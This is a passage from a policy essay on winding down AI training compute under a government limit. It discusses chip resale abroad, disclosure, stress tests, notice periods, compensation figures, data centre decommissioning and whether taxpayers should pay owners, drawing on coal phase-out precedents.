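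Finally, unlike a coal plant, chips can be moved out of the country that retires them. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, worth about $300 million at the price Scher and colleagues use, fill some 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes. Two large cargo planes could carry them to a country that doesn't limit AI compute.

Selling the chips abroad would spare the owner and its lenders much of their loss, but the buyer could continue the training. A government that forbids such sales keeps the limit intact but removes the owner's best way of recovering its money. The government could then pay only for chips that inspectors can still find at a registered site, which would give owners a reason to keep them there.

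### One possible sequence

The following wind-down combines the methods used in coal phase-outs with ordinary financial supervision. No government has tried it on AI compute, so it is an inference from those two practices.

**Disclosure.** Companies would report how they divide their compute between training and inference, which chips they have pledged to lenders, and who has guaranteed the chips' resale value. In *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg 2026), Barr warns that opacity can make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". With better information, investors would be less likely to sell the shares and bonds of companies that a limit would barely affect. But heavily exposed companies would probably face higher borrowing costs as soon as they reported.

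**A stress test for a training limit.** Central banks have begun to study AI shocks other than a training limit. Warsh said in November that Fed staff were evaluating scenarios for AI's effects. The Bank of England is considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, 2026). It is already running a separate test of private markets, with 46 firms taking part and a final report due in 2027 (The Business Times, *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test*, 2026). The shocks in that test include interest rates of 7%, a 35% fall in British share prices and several involving AI (信報財經新聞, *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試*).

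None of these exercises is known to include a training limit. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models almost the opposite danger, in which AI spreads so fast that workers' lost income cuts demand. A scenario for a training limit would include many clusters entering the inference market in the same quarter, calls on the chipmakers' guarantees, and a halt in start-up funding.

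The stress test would mainly protect lenders and their depositors, because supervisors could ask weak banks and insurers to raise capital before a limit took effect. It would not protect shareholders. Supervisors could include the scenario every year alongside others, so that investors would not take it as a sign that a limit was coming.

Governments could match the notice period to the life of the chips. They would freeze training runs at their current size immediately, to prevent a rush to start larger ones, and then lower the ceiling on a published schedule. AI hardware lasts four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow's research summary *Off the Books* (2026), which cites *Fortune*. Five years' notice would therefore cover most chips already installed.

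People who think the next few models could be catastrophic will find five years far too long. But an owner that can move its cluster to inference recovers its spending much sooner. The table shows how much of the $10 billion spent on a new cluster its owner would fail to recover, in billions of dollars, depending on how much notice the owner gets and whether inference income falls once many clusters have moved to inference.

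| Notice | Inference income holds | Inference income falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 3.53 |
| One year | 0.98 | 2.22 |
| Two years | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| Three years | 0 | 0 |

With two years' notice, the owner would recover nearly all the spending if inference prices hold, and with three years' notice, all of it even if prices fell 20%. If the limit required a shutdown, the owner would need four years' notice. Notice does not cover the profit the owner had hoped to make, and it leaves the public exposed to whatever developers train during the notice period.

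The figures above assume that the limit allows clusters to move to inference. Conversion protects owners, lenders and landlords, but it leaves losses for companies that already sold inference and now face lower prices, and for suppliers that serve only frontier training.

Some AI companies with short leases also guarantee the resale value of what they rent. Shaping Tomorrow mentions a $28 billion guarantee by Meta. If Meta left after a limit on compute and the value had fallen, its shareholders would bear the loss instead of the landlord's lenders.

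A joint project that excluded some developers could buy the chips they could no longer use for frontier training. The example cluster is worth $5.20 billion for inference and $7.80 billion for frontier training, so any price in between would leave both sides better off. At $6.50 billion, the developer would recover half of the profit it would otherwise forgo, without a subsidy. This would work only if the project needed the extra compute and the contract stopped the developer from spending the money on a new training cluster elsewhere.

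A government would pay only for book value that notice and conversion had not covered, and only on chips bought before the announcement. The payment on a new cluster with one year's notice would be $0.98 billion if inference prices hold. The money would go to lenders first and arrive before the chips wore out. An owner whose tenant still had to pay the full rent would get nothing.

This would protect lenders and return most of what owners had spent. Shareholders would still lose future profits, which is by far the largest loss. In a joint project, the member companies could pay for it through a levy, because they would gain from having fewer rivals.

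Even a well-planned limit might frighten lenders into demanding much higher returns. A central bank could lend against the example cluster and spare its owner the $0.67 billion lost in a forced sale priced to give the buyer a 15.5% return. The loan could not make up the $0.82 billion lost to a temporary 30% drop in inference prices, because that is a real fall in income.

Many holders of risky data centre debt are insurers and investment funds, but central banks lend mainly to banks. Barr also worries about hedge funds, whose heavy borrowing could force them to sell quickly and push prices down further. In 2020 the Fed helped borrowers other than banks by buying corporate bonds through a special company, with Treasury money to absorb losses. A similar scheme for AI debt would work best if it were ready before the announcement, but lenders who knew about it might take more risk.

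### Sites and local budgets

Closing a data centre leaves a very large building, electronic waste and a power connection. According to Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*, Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires owners to remove equipment and cabling within twelve months of the end of a data centre's useful life, and to post bonds to cover the work. Bonds from an outside insurer would avoid the problems self-bonding caused at American coal mines. But the twelve-month rule could conflict with a pause if governments wanted the chips kept on site under monitoring. An agreement would have to say whether a paused data centre has reached the end of its useful life.

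Electricity contracts could add to the owner's losses. Since 2025, Ohio has required data centres of 25 megawatts or more to pay for most of the power capacity they reserve, even if they use less. They must commit for a start-up period plus at least eight years, or pay an exit fee. This protects households from paying for unused power lines, but an owner whose cluster shut down in its third year would owe at least five more years of charges. Compensation based on the book value of the chips would not cover these charges.

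Local governments would lose tax revenue in a shutdown but would probably keep most of it if the clusters moved to inference. Coal regions received far more of the promised compensation than coal owners. Data centres employ few permanent workers, so their towns would mainly need help replacing the tax revenue, perhaps for a few years until a new tenant arrived. A state could also take over an abandoned site and either run the computers itself or use the power connection for a solar farm, as several states have done at old coal plants.

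### Should taxpayers pay at all?

One argument for paying investors nothing is that they have already been paid for the risk. A lender that charges two percentage points more than the government pays on its own bonds earns an extra $100 million a year on a $5 billion loan. If the risk materialises and taxpayers repay the loan, the lender is paid twice. Shareholders have even less of a claim, because they would have kept the whole gain if AI had gone well.

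Courts and regulators offer some support for this view. The European Commission found that German law probably required no payment to RWE, and Dutch courts dismissed the owners' claims. Enough German hard-coal plants have since closed without compensation to meet the legal limits through 2029. Nacke (2023) notes in *The cost of phasing out coal* that critics say compensation burdens taxpayers, supports established companies and may prolong the use of coal. The last problem could be worse for AI, because investors who expect a government buyout can build a data centre in a year or two. The recipients would include some of the richest companies in the world.

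The case for paying owners is that a limit might never happen otherwise. Nacke points out that owners of younger, more valuable assets have more to lose and resist more. Their companies lobby, upgrade old plants and build new ones. AI companies have younger assets than coal companies had, far more money and the option of moving abroad. Each year they delayed a limit would add hundreds of billions of dollars of new equipment to the eventual loss. The $38 billion for moving twenty new clusters to inference without notice could be small by comparison.

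Payment also buys cooperation that a government can't easily compel. Germany got a closure schedule and a promise not to sue, and Alberta's contracts survived a change of government. An AI limit would depend even more on the owner's cooperation, because inspectors would need access to the company's records and machines. The company would have more reason to grant that access if payment depended on it.

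The argument for payment seems stronger between countries than within them. A government can limit data centres in its own territory, and with two or three years' notice most owners would recover their spending without help. It cannot impose a limit on other countries, and those whose companies would lose the most have little reason to sign a treaty without compensation. The coal figures fit this distinction, since more than half of the $209 billion was international money and most of the rest went to regions rather than owners. A treaty might therefore need to offer something to South Korea and Taiwan, such as guaranteed orders for the chips still needed for inference, even if it offered nothing to the shareholders of American AI companies.
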